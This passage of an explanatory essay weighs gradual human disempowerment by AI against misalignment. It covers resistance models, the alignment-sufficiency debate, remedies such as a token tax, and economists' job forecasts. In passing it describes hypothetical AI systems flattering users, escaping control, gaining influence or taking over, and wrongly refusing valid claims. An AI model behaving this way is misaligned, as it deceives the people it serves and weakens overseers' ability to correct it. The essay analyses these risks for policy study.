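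Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences' Institute of Philosophy, thinks theories of gradual disempowerment leave out almost all of this. His August 2026 paper examines the theory of Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, add up until society collapses.

Both theories rely on feedback, in which one loss leads to another. Jedlička objects that this feedback only makes the danger worse. Neither theory includes feedback in which a harm provokes resistance that reduces the harm.

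An invented model shows how much this matters. Let *x* be the share of their influence that people have lost, and suppose that it changes each year by:

change in *x* = 0.2*x* − *kx*²

The first term is the feedback that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The second is resistance, which grows quickly as people notice what is happening, and *k* is its strength. If people have lost 5% of their influence and nobody resists (*k* = 0), they will have lost more than half within thirteen years. The loss stops at 20% if *k* is 1, and at 80% if *k* is 0.25.

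Jedlička traces the omission to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's image, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Jedlička doubts that disempowerment would be the same everywhere, because different societies may decide differently. The European Union's protections for workers might soften the effects of job loss, while China's Communist Party could control both how AI spreads and what people hear about it.

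Jedlička also expects people to take sides. Employees of AI companies, their suppliers and perhaps people attached to AI companions might form a bloc of "AI-loyalists". People who lose work or independence might become "anti-AI radicals". Psychologists have found that people often try to restore a freedom they feel someone is taking away. They call this reactance, and Jedlička thinks intrusive AI could provoke it too.

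#### The "social singularity"

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI advances so quickly that it transforms society. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a rupture that people cause because they expect this point to arrive. Their response has to be strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so an ordinary protest or a delayed regulation doesn't count.

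Such a rupture could come years before the technology does. Suppose that by 2028 most office workers in a country believe AI will take their jobs by 2030. They hold a general strike, and the government stops the construction of data centres. By acting on their belief, the workers might then prevent the AI they feared from ever arriving.

Jedlička doesn't try to predict when this might happen, and points out that revolutions often surprise even the people who take part in them. The sociologist Mark Granovetter, whom he cites, explained why in 1978 with the example of a crowd of 100 people. One will riot alone, another will join once one person is rioting, a third once two are, and so on up to the last, who waits for 99 others. The first person throws a stone, and soon all 100 are rioting. But if the second person waits for two others instead of one, nobody joins the first. The two crowds are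 almost equally angry, so a survey could hardly have detected the difference.

Jedlička is surely right that a society would not lose most of its influence without a struggle. But he shows only that resistance is likely, not that it would work. He acknowledges that the machine-breaking he uses as a precedent often had little lasting direct effect, and that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before any revolt. He also says his framework is not a complete predictive model.

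### What Kulveit and colleagues could answer

Kulveit and colleagues could reply that their theory explains why resistance would fail, since strikes and boycotts lose their force when nobody needs the people taking part. In the invented model, *k* would fall as *x* rises, so resistance would be weakest when people had most reason to resist. Jedlička objects that they only assume an AI-enhanced security apparatus would hold back a revolution. They could answer that one of the main reasons revolutions have succeeded is that states needed human soldiers and police, and a state with such an apparatus no longer would.

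Timing is then crucial. If AI takes over office work long before machines can replace riot police, there may be years when people have good reason to revolt and the government still needs humans to stop them. Jedlička's view is most convincing for those years. If both changes came at about the same time, Kulveit and colleagues would have the better argument.

They could also point out that people may not notice a gradual loss, or may not mind it. In relative disempowerment, people grow richer while their share of the economy shrinks. Few people would riot over a smaller share while their lives were getting better. The Swing rioters, by contrast, knew what they had lost and where to find the threshing machines that had replaced them.

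Finally, Kulveit and colleagues propose ways to protect people's influence, so they don't think society has to be passive. Their theory is better read as a warning about what could happen if resistance is weak or comes too late. On that reading, Jedlička's critique mostly adds to the theory.

### What unrest could do to AI

Unrest could slow AI down or change how people use it. In an earlier version of *Rage Against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth reported that farmers and inventors in areas that had Swing riots adopted and patented new technology more slowly for decades afterwards. This result deserves some caution because the main text of the published article leaves it out. A slower pace would give displaced workers more time to find other jobs, but it would delay any benefits of AI, such as new medicines.

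Governments could try to prevent the unrest instead. In a London School of Economics blog post, the two economists recommend considering better welfare and more alternative jobs rather than limits on how fast technology spreads. Their evidence on parishes near manufacturing towns supports the recommendation on jobs. Welfare payments would do less for people whose main grievance was lost status.

Unrest could also make matters worse. Jedlička warns that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order and delay change for decades. A government frightened by riots might buy AI surveillance to find the organisers and then keep using it after the riots ended. It might also rush through a badly written ban that stopped hospitals from using AI but exempted the police. People might also attack AI companies and their researchers, whose supporters might respond with violence.

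The army put down the Swing riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, most of which the government commuted. The riots also helped persuade Parliament to pass the Reform Act of 1832, but the Act gave the vote mostly to middle-class men. Most farm labourers could not vote until 1884.

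## Whether solving alignment would remove the risk

The Swing rioters smashed threshing machines that did exactly what the farmers who bought them wanted, so more obedient machines would not have helped the labourers. Workers displaced by AI, however, can ask it for advice. Some AI safety researchers think that if engineers solved alignment, honest advice and human ownership of AI would keep at least some people in control. Others think that much of the danger would remain.

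### If every AI system were faithful

If every AI system did what its user wanted, answered truthfully and stopped when its user told it to, misalignment would no longer be a problem. But most of the links between a falling need for human labour and a loss of human influence would remain.

| Link | Would it still hold? |
|---|---|
| Employers replace people with AI | Yes, and perhaps sooner |
| Labour's share of income falls | Yes, if AI can do most work |
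| Governments and firms have less reason to invest in people | Yes, because this depends on where their income comes from |
| Rulers need fewer soldiers and officials | Yes, because a faithful machine carries out its orders |
| People fail to notice what they are losing | Less often, if they ask AI and believe the answer |
| People notice but cannot act together | Disputed |
| Power passes from people to AI systems | Disputed |

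Solving alignment might lead employers to replace people sooner, because faithful systems need less supervision. Some of the insurance firm's sixteen remaining claims handlers presumably direct the system and catch its errors. The firm would need fewer of these handlers if its managers could trust the system completely.

Faithful machines could also make a ruler more dangerous. In the 1991 Soviet coup, troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, but machines faithful to the plotters would have done so.

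Job loss and misalignment have separate causes, in that people could lose their wages and much of their bargaining power without any misaligned AI. The dispute is about whether this would stop at a very unequal society or continue until no human was in charge.

### The case that alignment would be enough

When Kulveit and colleagues posted their paper on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected that alignment would prevent the outcome they feared. He meant "single-single" alignment, in which each AI system faithfully serves one person or organisation, and he assumed that achieving this would cost little.

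Greenblatt expects people in charge to ask their AI systems what would happen before they change how a company or country is run. If the AI systems predicted that the people in charge would lose all their power, those people would do something else. They would only need to want to keep their own power, and would not have to be generous or cooperate with anyone.

He also expects people to keep what they own. Suppose a pension fund holds 1% of the world's capital, and its AI invests as skilfully as anyone else's. If the world's wealth grows a hundredfold, so does the fund's, and its share stays at 1%. An AI system that served nobody could not pull ahead with a better strategy, because the fund's AI could copy it. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, calls this the strategy-stealing assumption.

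The assumption has exceptions. A pension fund has to pay pensions, so it grows more slowly than an owner who reinvests everything. In Christiano's example, unaligned AI starts with 1% of the world's resources and devotes all of them to gaining influence, while humans devote a tenth of theirs. The AI might then end up with about 10% of the influence. Christiano regards this as a bad but one-time loss that leaves humans with most of the power.

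Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the study of AI-enabled coups, makes a similar case in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do, governments can tax those wages at more than 50% and give people the proceeds. People with money also decide which films and ideas sell, even if AI makes all of them.

Davidson finds it especially hard to see how the most powerful people would lose control. A few dozen people might run the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China. They could all consult truthful, superintelligent assistants, and they would be few enough to negotiate. They would also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier because anyone who cheats can expect retaliation. Davidson guesses that all humans losing power despite technical alignment is a tenth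 as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

Fabien Roger, another AI safety researcher, thought total disempowerment was unlikely under three conditions: AI systems are honest enough that their makers can prevent serious deception, they do not get strong property rights before people can trust them fully, and no world war breaks out. He asked for a concrete story in which these conditions hold and power still passes to machines. He also asked why, if people were starving while the economy built golden statues of AI gods, a politician wouldn't win an election by promising to stop it.

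These arguments are good, but they show only that *some* humans would probably keep power, which is much less than a worker might hope for. Davidson accepts that AI could concentrate economic power among a few owners, executives and officials. Greenblatt worries about people using AI to seize power, and says the typical person should not find his argument reassuring.

In an example from the same discussion, one company pays a person $5,000 a month and spends another $5,000 on five AI workers. Its competitor spends the whole $10,000 on ten AI workers, gets more work done for the same money, and attracts the investors. Making the AI faithful does not help the person who loses the job, although the competitor's investors, who are also human, get richer.

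### Why good advice might not be enough

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of the gradual disempowerment paper, replied to Greenblatt on the forum and later discussed the objection at length on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. He accepts much of the objection and calls aligned advisers "the biggest reason for hope", but he gives two reasons why they might not be enough.

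People can all see a disaster coming and still fail to prevent it. Duvenaud's examples include the approach of a world war and the way companies grow more bureaucratic. On a smaller scale, viewers of online video regret watching clickbait, and its makers know it is bad, but a maker who switches to long educational films loses viewers. That would still happen if every maker had a faithful AI.

The employers in Falk and Tsoukalas's model have the same problem. They foresee the damage and replace workers anyway, so advice would help them only if it helped them reach and enforce an agreement.

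AI might also be good at solving collective problems. In a comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the paper, Duvenaud said he was unsure whether such problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. He imagined several small states in an arms race, each with an AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race. Or they might compete to make threats they could not take back, or the weaker states might reject a complicated agreement, fearing it would eventually leave them powerless.

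Davidson's small group of leaders could probably solve such problems more easily than millions of displaced workers could. That makes the leaders more likely to keep their power, but it doesn't give them a reason to share it.

Duvenaud's second reason is that states and companies may not let people have AI that is truly faithful to them. Almost everyone agrees that AI should refuse to help build a bomb, but a government might also want it to refuse to organise an effective protest, and officials could keep the unrestricted version for themselves. Jan Kulveit imagined such an AI telling a citizen that the country is on course for gradual disempowerment and needs massive reform. It then explains that government overseers won't allow it to help, and offers mental health advice instead.

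People also have to want good advice. Steven Byrnes, who defended the word "accident" against Krueger, pointed out in the forum discussion that Venezuela's president Hugo Chávez could have consulted the best economists. They would have told him that price controls would hurt the country, but he either did not ask or did not listen. Byrnes doubted that a leader like Chávez would treat an AI adviser differently. He also set out the optimistic case, and was undecided overall.

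Even Davidson found one version of gradual disempowerment more convincing than he had expected. In it, about twenty companies compete to sell AI, and customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down distant dangers. Customers who want a truthful system can still buy one, but they are a shrinking minority. Davidson counts this as mild misalignment, because the systems do not serve their users' real interests. But if alignment means following instructions, an AI that flatters a customer who asks for flattery is aligned.

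Something similar could begin at work before AI replaces anyone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If people on those teams approve work that doesn't reflect their values, and the teams still win because they are faster, much of what a society produces could drift away from what anyone wants. The paper notes that relying on an assistant isn't a problem in itself. An editor loses nothing by letting AI check spelling, but might by letting it choose the front page.

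#### What staying in charge would cost

David Krueger, who also co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper, illustrated the disagreement with a simple model. Two teams of humans and AI systems compete, and whichever has more power at the end of the week survives. The people in team A tell their AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The people in team B give the same instruction but add that the humans must stay in charge. Krueger predicted that team A would survive but its humans would no longer be in power.

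Greenblatt replied that if alignment were solved, humans could stay in charge using very few resources. Team B's AI could do everything team A's did, use a tiny share of its resources to keep its humans alive, and let them decide later how to use what it had won. If the two teams started evenly matched, team B would win nearly half the time.

Team B would do much worse without a solution to alignment. In Greenblatt's example, team B is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind team A to three months ahead. It pauses for a month to work on alignment, and this work succeeds half the time. Because of the pause, team B wins only if it started more than a month ahead, a one-in-three chance. The chance that its humans end up in charge is therefore one in six.

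Greenblatt thinks people would have to make sacrifices for alignment only once, while he takes Krueger to believe that they would have to keep making them. Greenblatt's view is more convincing for shareholders, who can collect dividends without understanding the business. Krueger's is more convincing for government, because if AI systems can simulate a cabinet meeting in seconds, ministers who take a week to think will slow decisions down every time, however well aligned the systems are.

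### Whom the AI serves

An AI system can't be faithful to everyone, because people want different things. For example, the dockworkers whose strike a ruler broke with AI could have used AI too, but how much it helped them would have depended on whom it served.

| The AI serves | What it does during the strike |
|---|---|
| Its user | Helps the organisers plan, and helps the ruler find them |
| A firm | Runs the cranes for the port's owners |
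| A state | Identifies the organisers if the government wants them |
| Humanity | Weighs everyone's interests, in a way that people would dispute |

Greenblatt and Davidson mostly have the first row in mind. Kulveit replied that AI is usually built and deployed by organisations, rarely by individuals. In his view, a chief executive or prime minister partly serves the organisation they lead, and would lose their position if they stopped. An AI system that served a company's growth could therefore be perfectly aligned with the company but do little for its staff, its customers or even its chief executive.

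Greenblatt agreed that aligning every AI system to an organisation's mission statement would be dangerous. But he expects shareholders and voters to see the danger and insist on systems that answer to them. This is plausible for large shareholders, but people with no job and no shares could insist only by voting.

States have an additional problem, because factions disagree about what the state's goals should be. Duvenaud imagined a government that adopts a slightly superhuman AI. Some officials want it to care about world peace and others about national interests, so it gets a confused mix of both goals. Factions then compete to rewrite its instructions. Although every rewrite may work as its writers intended, the AI ends up promoting the growth of one part of the state, and everyone else permanently loses influence.

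Two recent papers make the general point that alignment alone does not make AI safe. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that human values do not define a single, fixed target, and that a system perfectly aligned with one target can still cause harm through its interactions with other systems and institutions. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that an AI powerful enough to dominate humanity would be catastrophic in the hands of malicious or thoughtless people because it would do what they wanted. Better alignment makes an AI takeover less likely, but it also makes AI a more reliable tool for people who want to seize power.

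#### A dispute about a word

Some of the disagreement comes from two uses of the word "alignment". Kulveit and colleagues define it in a footnote as the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, and apply it to societies as well as AI. Duvenaud has called the misalignment of a civilisation "possibly a second alignment problem", and elsewhere described gradual disempowerment as perhaps a subset or extension of the first.

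In a reply to Davidson, Kulveit distinguished two meanings of "aligned". He thinks people could still lose control if an aligned AI is one that does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. He agrees that they would keep control if it instead carries out what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection. But alignment in this second sense would prevent the loss of control almost by definition, because achieving it would include resolving most political disputes.

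The narrower meaning of "alignment" is more useful. A developer can test whether a model follows instructions and stops on command, but no laboratory test can show whether a tax system will still serve people who have lost their jobs. Calling both problems "alignment" could lead a government that had funded only technical work on AI models to think it had funded work on both.

### Poverty, powerlessness and extinction

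The two risks could lead to the same outcome even if they have different causes. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three meanings of "disempowerment". The paper is about AI systems that seize power, but its distinctions are also useful for thinking about job loss.

People suffer *domination* when someone else has illegitimate power over what they do. They suffer *incapacitation* when they lose the ability to build a good life, which includes getting food and shelter, forming friendships and doing something meaningful. Humanity suffers *disenfranchisement* when humans no longer influence the course of civilisation.

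Disenfranchisement and incapacitation can each happen without the other. In one of Bales's examples, humans keep most of the Earth's resources and live well, while AI systems use the rest of the Milky Way to build their own civilisation. Humanity is largely disenfranchised, but nobody is incapacitated. By contrast, a claims handler who can't find work and loses their home is partly incapacitated, even though humans still run the world.

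Under Bales's definition, humanity is not fully disenfranchised as long as one human dictator shapes civilisation. If Greenblatt and Davidson are right about faithful AI, alignment would probably prevent disenfranchisement in this sense. But it would not prevent a few people from dominating everyone else, and most people might not care much whether a machine or a billionaire held power over them.

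The need for labour matters in Bales's account too. He argues that AI systems have most reason to dominate people when they are strong enough to do so but still gain from human labour or fear human resistance. Much stronger systems would have little to gain from controlling people. This could be good news, but Bales adds that systems with no use for people would also have one less reason to avoid harming them. Similarly, a human ruler who needs miners may force them to work, while one who doesn't may leave them alone or let them starve.

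None of these outcomes is the same as extinction, but Jess Whittlestone, who worked with Clarke on structural risk, argues in *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk* that they may be closer to it than they seem. At a 2023 hearing, US Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted a warning by OpenAI's Sam Altman that superhuman intelligence might threaten humanity's existence, and suggested that Altman may have been thinking of jobs. Whittlestone thinks people on Twitter were quite reasonable to mock him, but she argues that if AI replaced almost all human work, people might become so powerless that they had little control over the resources they needed to survive.

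Whittlestone says that this depends on debatable assumptions: that AI will do most mental work better than people, that employers will automate most valuable work, and that humans will lose high-level control of the AI systems running the economy. Job loss alone does not cause that loss of control. If the systems still do what their owners want, somebody controls them, and mass death would require those owners to cause it, allow it or collectively fail to stop it.

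Duvenaud describes how that might happen slowly. Most people might live in luxury apartments for a long time while the machine economy grew around them. Eventually it would need so much land or energy that keeping the apartments became expensive, and people might come to see them as a selfish waste of resources that could support millions of digital minds. In his interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud admitted that he had no decisive argument that humans would not keep a small share of the wealth for ever. Extinction is therefore the least well-supported of these outcomes, since poverty and domination require much weaker assumptions.

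It also matters whether people could recover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines disempowerment as permanent only if people lose both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. Ten years of mass unemployment in a country with free elections would be terrible, but it would not meet this definition. Disempowerment might be permanent even in a country that still held elections, if they no longer had any effect on the decisions that mattered and nobody could change that.

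### What each remedy would restore

People who lose their jobs to AI can lose income, bargaining power and political influence, and many policies restore only one of these.

| Measure | Income | Bargaining power | Political influence | Would it reduce loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | If people find work | If employers need the new skill | Indirectly | No |
| Cash payments | Yes | A little | Little | No |
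| Shared ownership of AI | Yes | A little | Some, if owners can vote | Slightly |
| Token tax | By funding other measures | Little | Little | Perhaps, through audits |
| Reserving some jobs for people | For those who hold them | Yes | Yes, in the right jobs | Yes, in the right jobs |
| Slower adoption of AI | For a time | For a time | For a time | Probably |
| Better alignment | No | No | Perhaps, through honest advice | Yes |

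Retraining is the only measure here that could restore workers' bargaining power by making employers need them again. But it works only if there is a job afterwards. A claims handler who spends two years learning bookkeeping gains nothing if AI can do bookkeeping by then.

Cash payments help whether or not there is other work. They also give people slightly more bargaining power, since someone with a guaranteed income can refuse a bad job. But as Whittlestone points out, basic income proposals are meant to give people enough money to live on, which is different from giving them power in a society where they have no work.

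Duvenaud fears that basic income would make politics more hostile. Today one person can usually get richer by working, without making anyone else poorer. If everyone lived on payments from a fixed budget, each group could gain only at another's expense, and would have reason to argue that the others deserved less. He concedes that this would be less of a problem if people could persuade the government to enlarge the budget. Equal payments to everyone would also leave less to fight over.

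Shared ownership could be more secure than cash payments. A government might put shares in AI companies into a national fund, or give them directly to citizens. Shareholders would not have to ask for their income each year, and might get a vote on how the companies behaved. But if politicians controlled the fund, people would depend on the government as much as they would with cash payments, and citizens who could sell their shares might do so cheaply when they needed money.

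#### The token tax

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes collecting a share of AI's income through a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. AI companies already charge customers by the token, and they would owe the tax as a percentage added to each bill.

Governments would collect the tax where the customer is, not where the computers are, so countries that rent AI from abroad would also receive revenue. When an Argentine customer uses an American model, for example, Argentina would get some revenue even though the profits arise in the United States. This would replace some of the wage taxes that such countries could lose.

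AI companies could underreport their tokens to avoid tax, so Irwin and colleagues want the cloud companies that run the models to check. An auditor would first try to verify the number of tokens from the cloud company's records. If that failed, the AI company would pay a standard amount based on average use of that type of model, an idea borrowed from Norway's oil tax. As a last resort, the AI company would have to show the auditor how the model had produced its answers. For now, governments would have to rely on this last resort, because nobody has solved the technical problems with the first two methods. A firm could also avoid the tax by running a freely available model on its own computers.

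A larger gap in the proposal is that it would tax only final consumption. Irwin and colleagues say they would exempt a chatbot that one business sells to another, to avoid discouraging investment. The insurer that replaces its claims handlers is a business buying AI from another business, so on a literal reading it would pay no token tax. The tax could therefore raise money for displaced workers but would do little to stop firms from replacing them. The automation tax in Falk and Tsoukalas's model, by contrast, is meant to change the employer's decision.

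Irwin and colleagues prefer their token tax to a computing tax because they argue its revenue would not fall as AI became more efficient. If a model needed half as much computing to generate the same thousand tokens, a computing tax would raise half as much, while a token tax would raise the same amount. However, they define the token tax as a percentage of the price, so it would also raise half as much if competition halved the price. A fixed charge per token would avoid this.

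They also consider the political objections that AI companies might move to countries with lower taxes and that the United States might retaliate, as it threatened to do with tariffs when European countries taxed digital services. They suggest that a group of countries such as the European Union would be harder to intimidate than one country alone. They want the law passed while governments still have reasons to look after citizens, but the tax phased in only once AI profits become very large. Passing the law early is sensible because workers have the most bargaining power while governments still need them.

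#### Measures that would help with both risks

Most of these economic measures would do nothing to stop a misaligned system from escaping human control. The token tax might help incidentally. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips to catch firms that run their own models, and the same register could help investigators find an AI system running without permission.

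Keeping people in certain jobs would help more directly. Whittlestone suggests asking which jobs in politics, the economy and infrastructure humans should keep to retain power. This is a different question from which workers most need protection. There may be more insurance clerks than power-grid operators, but the operators can do much more to stop a dangerous system.

Reserving jobs for people could lead to worse decisions. Davidson thinks that if AI makes better decisions than people and is demonstrably faithful, refusing to hand it control could be a grave mistake, like letting a ten-year-old make the decisions. The case for reserving jobs is therefore strongest while people can't verify that AI is faithful. After that, the main reason to reserve them is to protect people from those who control the AI.

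### How the two risks combine

Let M be a catastrophe caused by misalignment, and D a catastrophe in which people lose their power for other reasons. The probability of at least one of them is:

total risk = P(M) + (1 − P(M)) × P(D | not M)

The last term is the probability of D given that M does not happen. The formula is correct whether or not the two risks are independent. All the figures in the table are invented.

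| | P(M) | P(D given not M) | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| Better alignment halves M and leaves D alone | 5% | 10% | 14.5% |
| Better alignment also helps against D | 5% | 6% | 10.7% |
| Better alignment makes D more likely | 5% | 16% | 20.2% |

In the second row, halving P(M) lowers the total by 4.5 percentage points instead of 5, because the second catastrophe still happens in some of the futures that avoid the first. The third row is closer to what Greenblatt and Davidson would expect, since faithful AI would give people honest warnings and help them negotiate. In the fourth row, faithful AI helps employers replace people and rulers do without soldiers. With these figures, better alignment would increase the total risk if it raised the conditional probability of D above about 14.7%.

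The fourth row is a reason to work on both problems at once. Alignment would still matter, because unfaithful AI would also endanger people who had lost their bargaining power.

The two risks also share causes. Competition can lead to rushed safety tests and faster job cuts, and it can push countries to automate their armies before they can be sure the machines are aligned.

Handing decisions to AI links the risks even more closely. One of the gradual disempowerment paper's co-authors told Roger that gradual disempowerment was interesting partly because it makes an AI takeover more likely. According to Bales, people voluntarily handing power to AI would help explain how it could seize more. Duvenaud told Wiblin that the future he considers most likely is one in which people gradually lose some of their influence, then lose the rest to an alignment failure or some other, faster takeover.

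The insurance firm shows how replacing workers could make misalignment harder to correct. While the firm has sixteen claims handlers, its managers can switch off a system that starts refusing valid claims, and the handlers can settle the urgent ones by hand. Once the last handler has left, switching off the system would stop all claim payments. The managers could still switch it off, but they would have a strong reason to wait and hope that the fault was small.

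A government could reduce this danger by requiring banks, hospitals and power companies to keep enough trained staff to run essential services without AI for several weeks. The rule would be expensive and would save only a small fraction of jobs, but it would give those workers some bargaining power, maintain their skills, and make it easier to switch off a system that had gone wrong.

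## How forecasters weigh job loss against loss of control

Applying the formula for combining the two risks requires real probabilities instead of invented ones. Forecasters have tried to estimate some of these, but mostly in separate surveys of different people. Economists tend to forecast the size of changes in employment, while AI safety researchers tend to forecast the probability of a catastrophe.

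### What economists expect

The most detailed forecasts about work come from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). Several of the researchers belong to the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, and Karger works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about world politics.

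The survey took about eight hours, and the final sample included only about one in forty of the experts the researchers contacted. The researchers weighted the economists' answers to match the experience and home continents of everyone they had invited. But economists willing to spend a working day answering questions about AI may think differently about it from those who aren't, and weighting can't correct for that.

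Each respondent divided 100% among three scenarios for AI in 2030.

| Scenario | Examples of what AI can do | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day | 38.6% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance software jobs that take five days; driving a taxi anywhere a person can | 47.4% |
| Rapid | Most mental and physical tasks better than people, including all clerical work | 14.0% |

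The scenarios counted an ability only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today. They describe what AI could do, not how widely firms would use it. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario a 12.6% chance, and the public gave it 18.1%.

These probabilities may already be out of date. According to Faisal's report, by November 2026 leading models could finish software tasks that take a person about a working week, but only half the time, which is too unreliable for the moderate scenario. Judged by benchmarks, though, AI's programming ability has probably passed the slow scenario four years early.

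The economists then made four sets of forecasts for the US economy, one based on their own view of AI's progress and one assuming each of the three scenarios. The table gives the median forecasts based on their own view and those assuming the rapid scenario.

| | Recent figure | 2030, own view | 2030, rapid AI | 2050, own view | 2050, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour force participation | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.1% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
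| Yearly economic growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Labour share | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Median household income | $80,610 | $83,967 | $87,000 | $93,175 | $100,000 |

Even in the rapid scenario, the forecasts for wealth concentration and labour force participation have precedents. The richest tenth last held 80% of American wealth in 1939, and participation was last below 60% in the 1960s, when far fewer women had paid jobs. The AI experts expected larger changes than the economists did. In the rapid scenario, they forecast economic growth of 5.3% a year by 2050 and a labour share of income of 40%.

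The economists expected unemployment of only 6% in 2050 in the rapid scenario, but that figure leaves out people who are not looking for work. With labour force participation at 55%, about 52 of every 100 adults would have a job, compared with 59 in November 2026.

Part of this decline is due to the ageing population, not AI, and participation falls to 59.2% by 2050 even in the slow scenario. The gap of about four percentage points between the slow and rapid scenarios represents roughly ten million workers. Karger and colleagues caution that the two scenarios would probably differ in other ways, so the gap is only a rough estimate of AI's effect.

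The forecasts for income and labour's share of the economy look like what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In the rapid scenario, the median household's income rises by 24% after inflation, while labour's share shrinks by nearly a fifth.

The economists were very unsure about the rapid scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same study, gives their 80% credible intervals, the ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true figure. For 2050, these ran from 1% to 7% a year for growth and from 45.5% to 61% for labour force participation. Participation of 61% would mean AI had hardly changed how many people work, while 45.5% would mean most adults neither had a job nor were looking for one.

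### Why large AI progress might bring modest economic change

The economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, yet their overall forecasts stay close to recent trends. This is partly because they consider rapid progress unlikely. If participation in 2050 would be about four percentage points lower after rapid progress than after slow progress, a 14% chance of rapid progress lowers the average forecast by only 0.6 percentage points.

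In their written comments, the economists most often mentioned how slowly new technology spreads. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity noticeably. In the rapid scenario, where AI overtakes people at most tasks by 2030, the economists expected people to use generative AI in 24% of working hours that year and 62% in 2050.

Some economists pointed to shortages of electricity and chips, and to the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. Others expected an ageing population, trade wars, lower immigration and climate change to offset part of AI's contribution to growth. A few thought rapid progress could damage the economy through unrest, war or an existential catastrophe. A forecaster can therefore predict low growth without doubting AI's power.

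Slow adoption is a good reason to expect modest changes by 2030, but a weaker one for 2050. Factories could not use electricity well until people had redesigned them, whereas AI in the rapid scenario could do much of the redesigning itself. The economists also expected about 20% of the labour force to work in office jobs in 2050 in the rapid scenario, almost exactly the same share as now. It is hard to see what all those office workers would do, unless laws required people to do the work or customers insisted on it. Superforecasters expected the share to fall to 16%.

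Karger and colleagues found that the economists disagreed mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. Tom Cunningham, one of the organisers of "We Must Act Now", had argued instead in 2025 that forecasters disagree about the economy mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve.

A quarter of the economists gave the rapid scenario less than a 7% chance, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. Labour force participation differs by four percentage points between the scenarios, so raising the chance from 7% to 20% moves the forecast for 2050 by only about half a point. Disagreement about what happens within the rapid scenario could move it much further. Better benchmark scores are therefore unlikely to settle the argument about jobs.

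### Six policies

Karger and colleagues also asked what effect each of six policies would have if the government introduced it alone. The table gives a range where the estimated effect under the economists' own view of AI's progress differed from the estimate under the rapid scenario.

| Policy | Forecast effect on participation in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Up to $25,000 a year for two years to retrain displaced workers | +0.5 to +1 point |
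| Unemployment benefits of 75% of former pay for up to 18 months | None |
| A basic income of $1,000 a month for every adult | −2 points |
| A "Manhattan Project" spending 0.4% of GDP a year on AI | None |
| A tax on heavy users of electricity for AI, paid out to consumers | None |
| A federal job at $15 an hour or more for anyone who wants one | +1 to +2 points |

Retraining was the most popular policy among the economists, with 72% in favour. In the rapid scenario, they expected it to raise labour force participation by one percentage point, or about 2.8 million workers. That would close less than half of the 2030 gap in participation between the rapid and slow scenarios. Several economists warned that AI might improve faster than people could retrain.

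Only 14% of the economists supported the job guarantee, although they expected it to raise participation the most. Among the public, 57% supported it. The two groups were closer on the basic income, which 37% of economists and 48% of the public supported.

Participation is a poor measure of whether these policies are good. A job guarantee raises it almost automatically, because everyone who takes one of the jobs counts as working. A basic income lowers it partly because some people can afford to stop working. The list also leaves out shared ownership of AI, so we can learn little from the answers about how to protect people's political influence.

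### What Metaculus forecasters expect by 2035

The *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* (2026) collects forecasts about American jobs on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. The table compares the median forecasts for 2035 from the first round with those from 5 December 2026. The last column gives the range to which the combined forecast assigns a 50% probability.

| Forecast for 2035 | First round | 5 December 2026 | Range in December |
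|---|---|---|---|
| Change in employment since 2025 | About −3% | −2.2% | −11.3% to +4.5% |
| Labour share | 55.6% | 55.7% | 51.0% to 60.3% |
| Long-term unemployment rate | 6.1% | 3.9% | 2.2% to 7.0% |
| Unemployment among new graduates | 12% | 10.5% | 7.9% to 13.6% |

Between 50 and 61 people had answered each of these questions by December. Most of the forecasts have become less alarming. The forecast for the average working week has risen from 34 hours to 36.5, compared with about 38 today. Forecasters may have been reassured by the lack of widespread job losses so far, or new forecasters may be more optimistic than the first ones.

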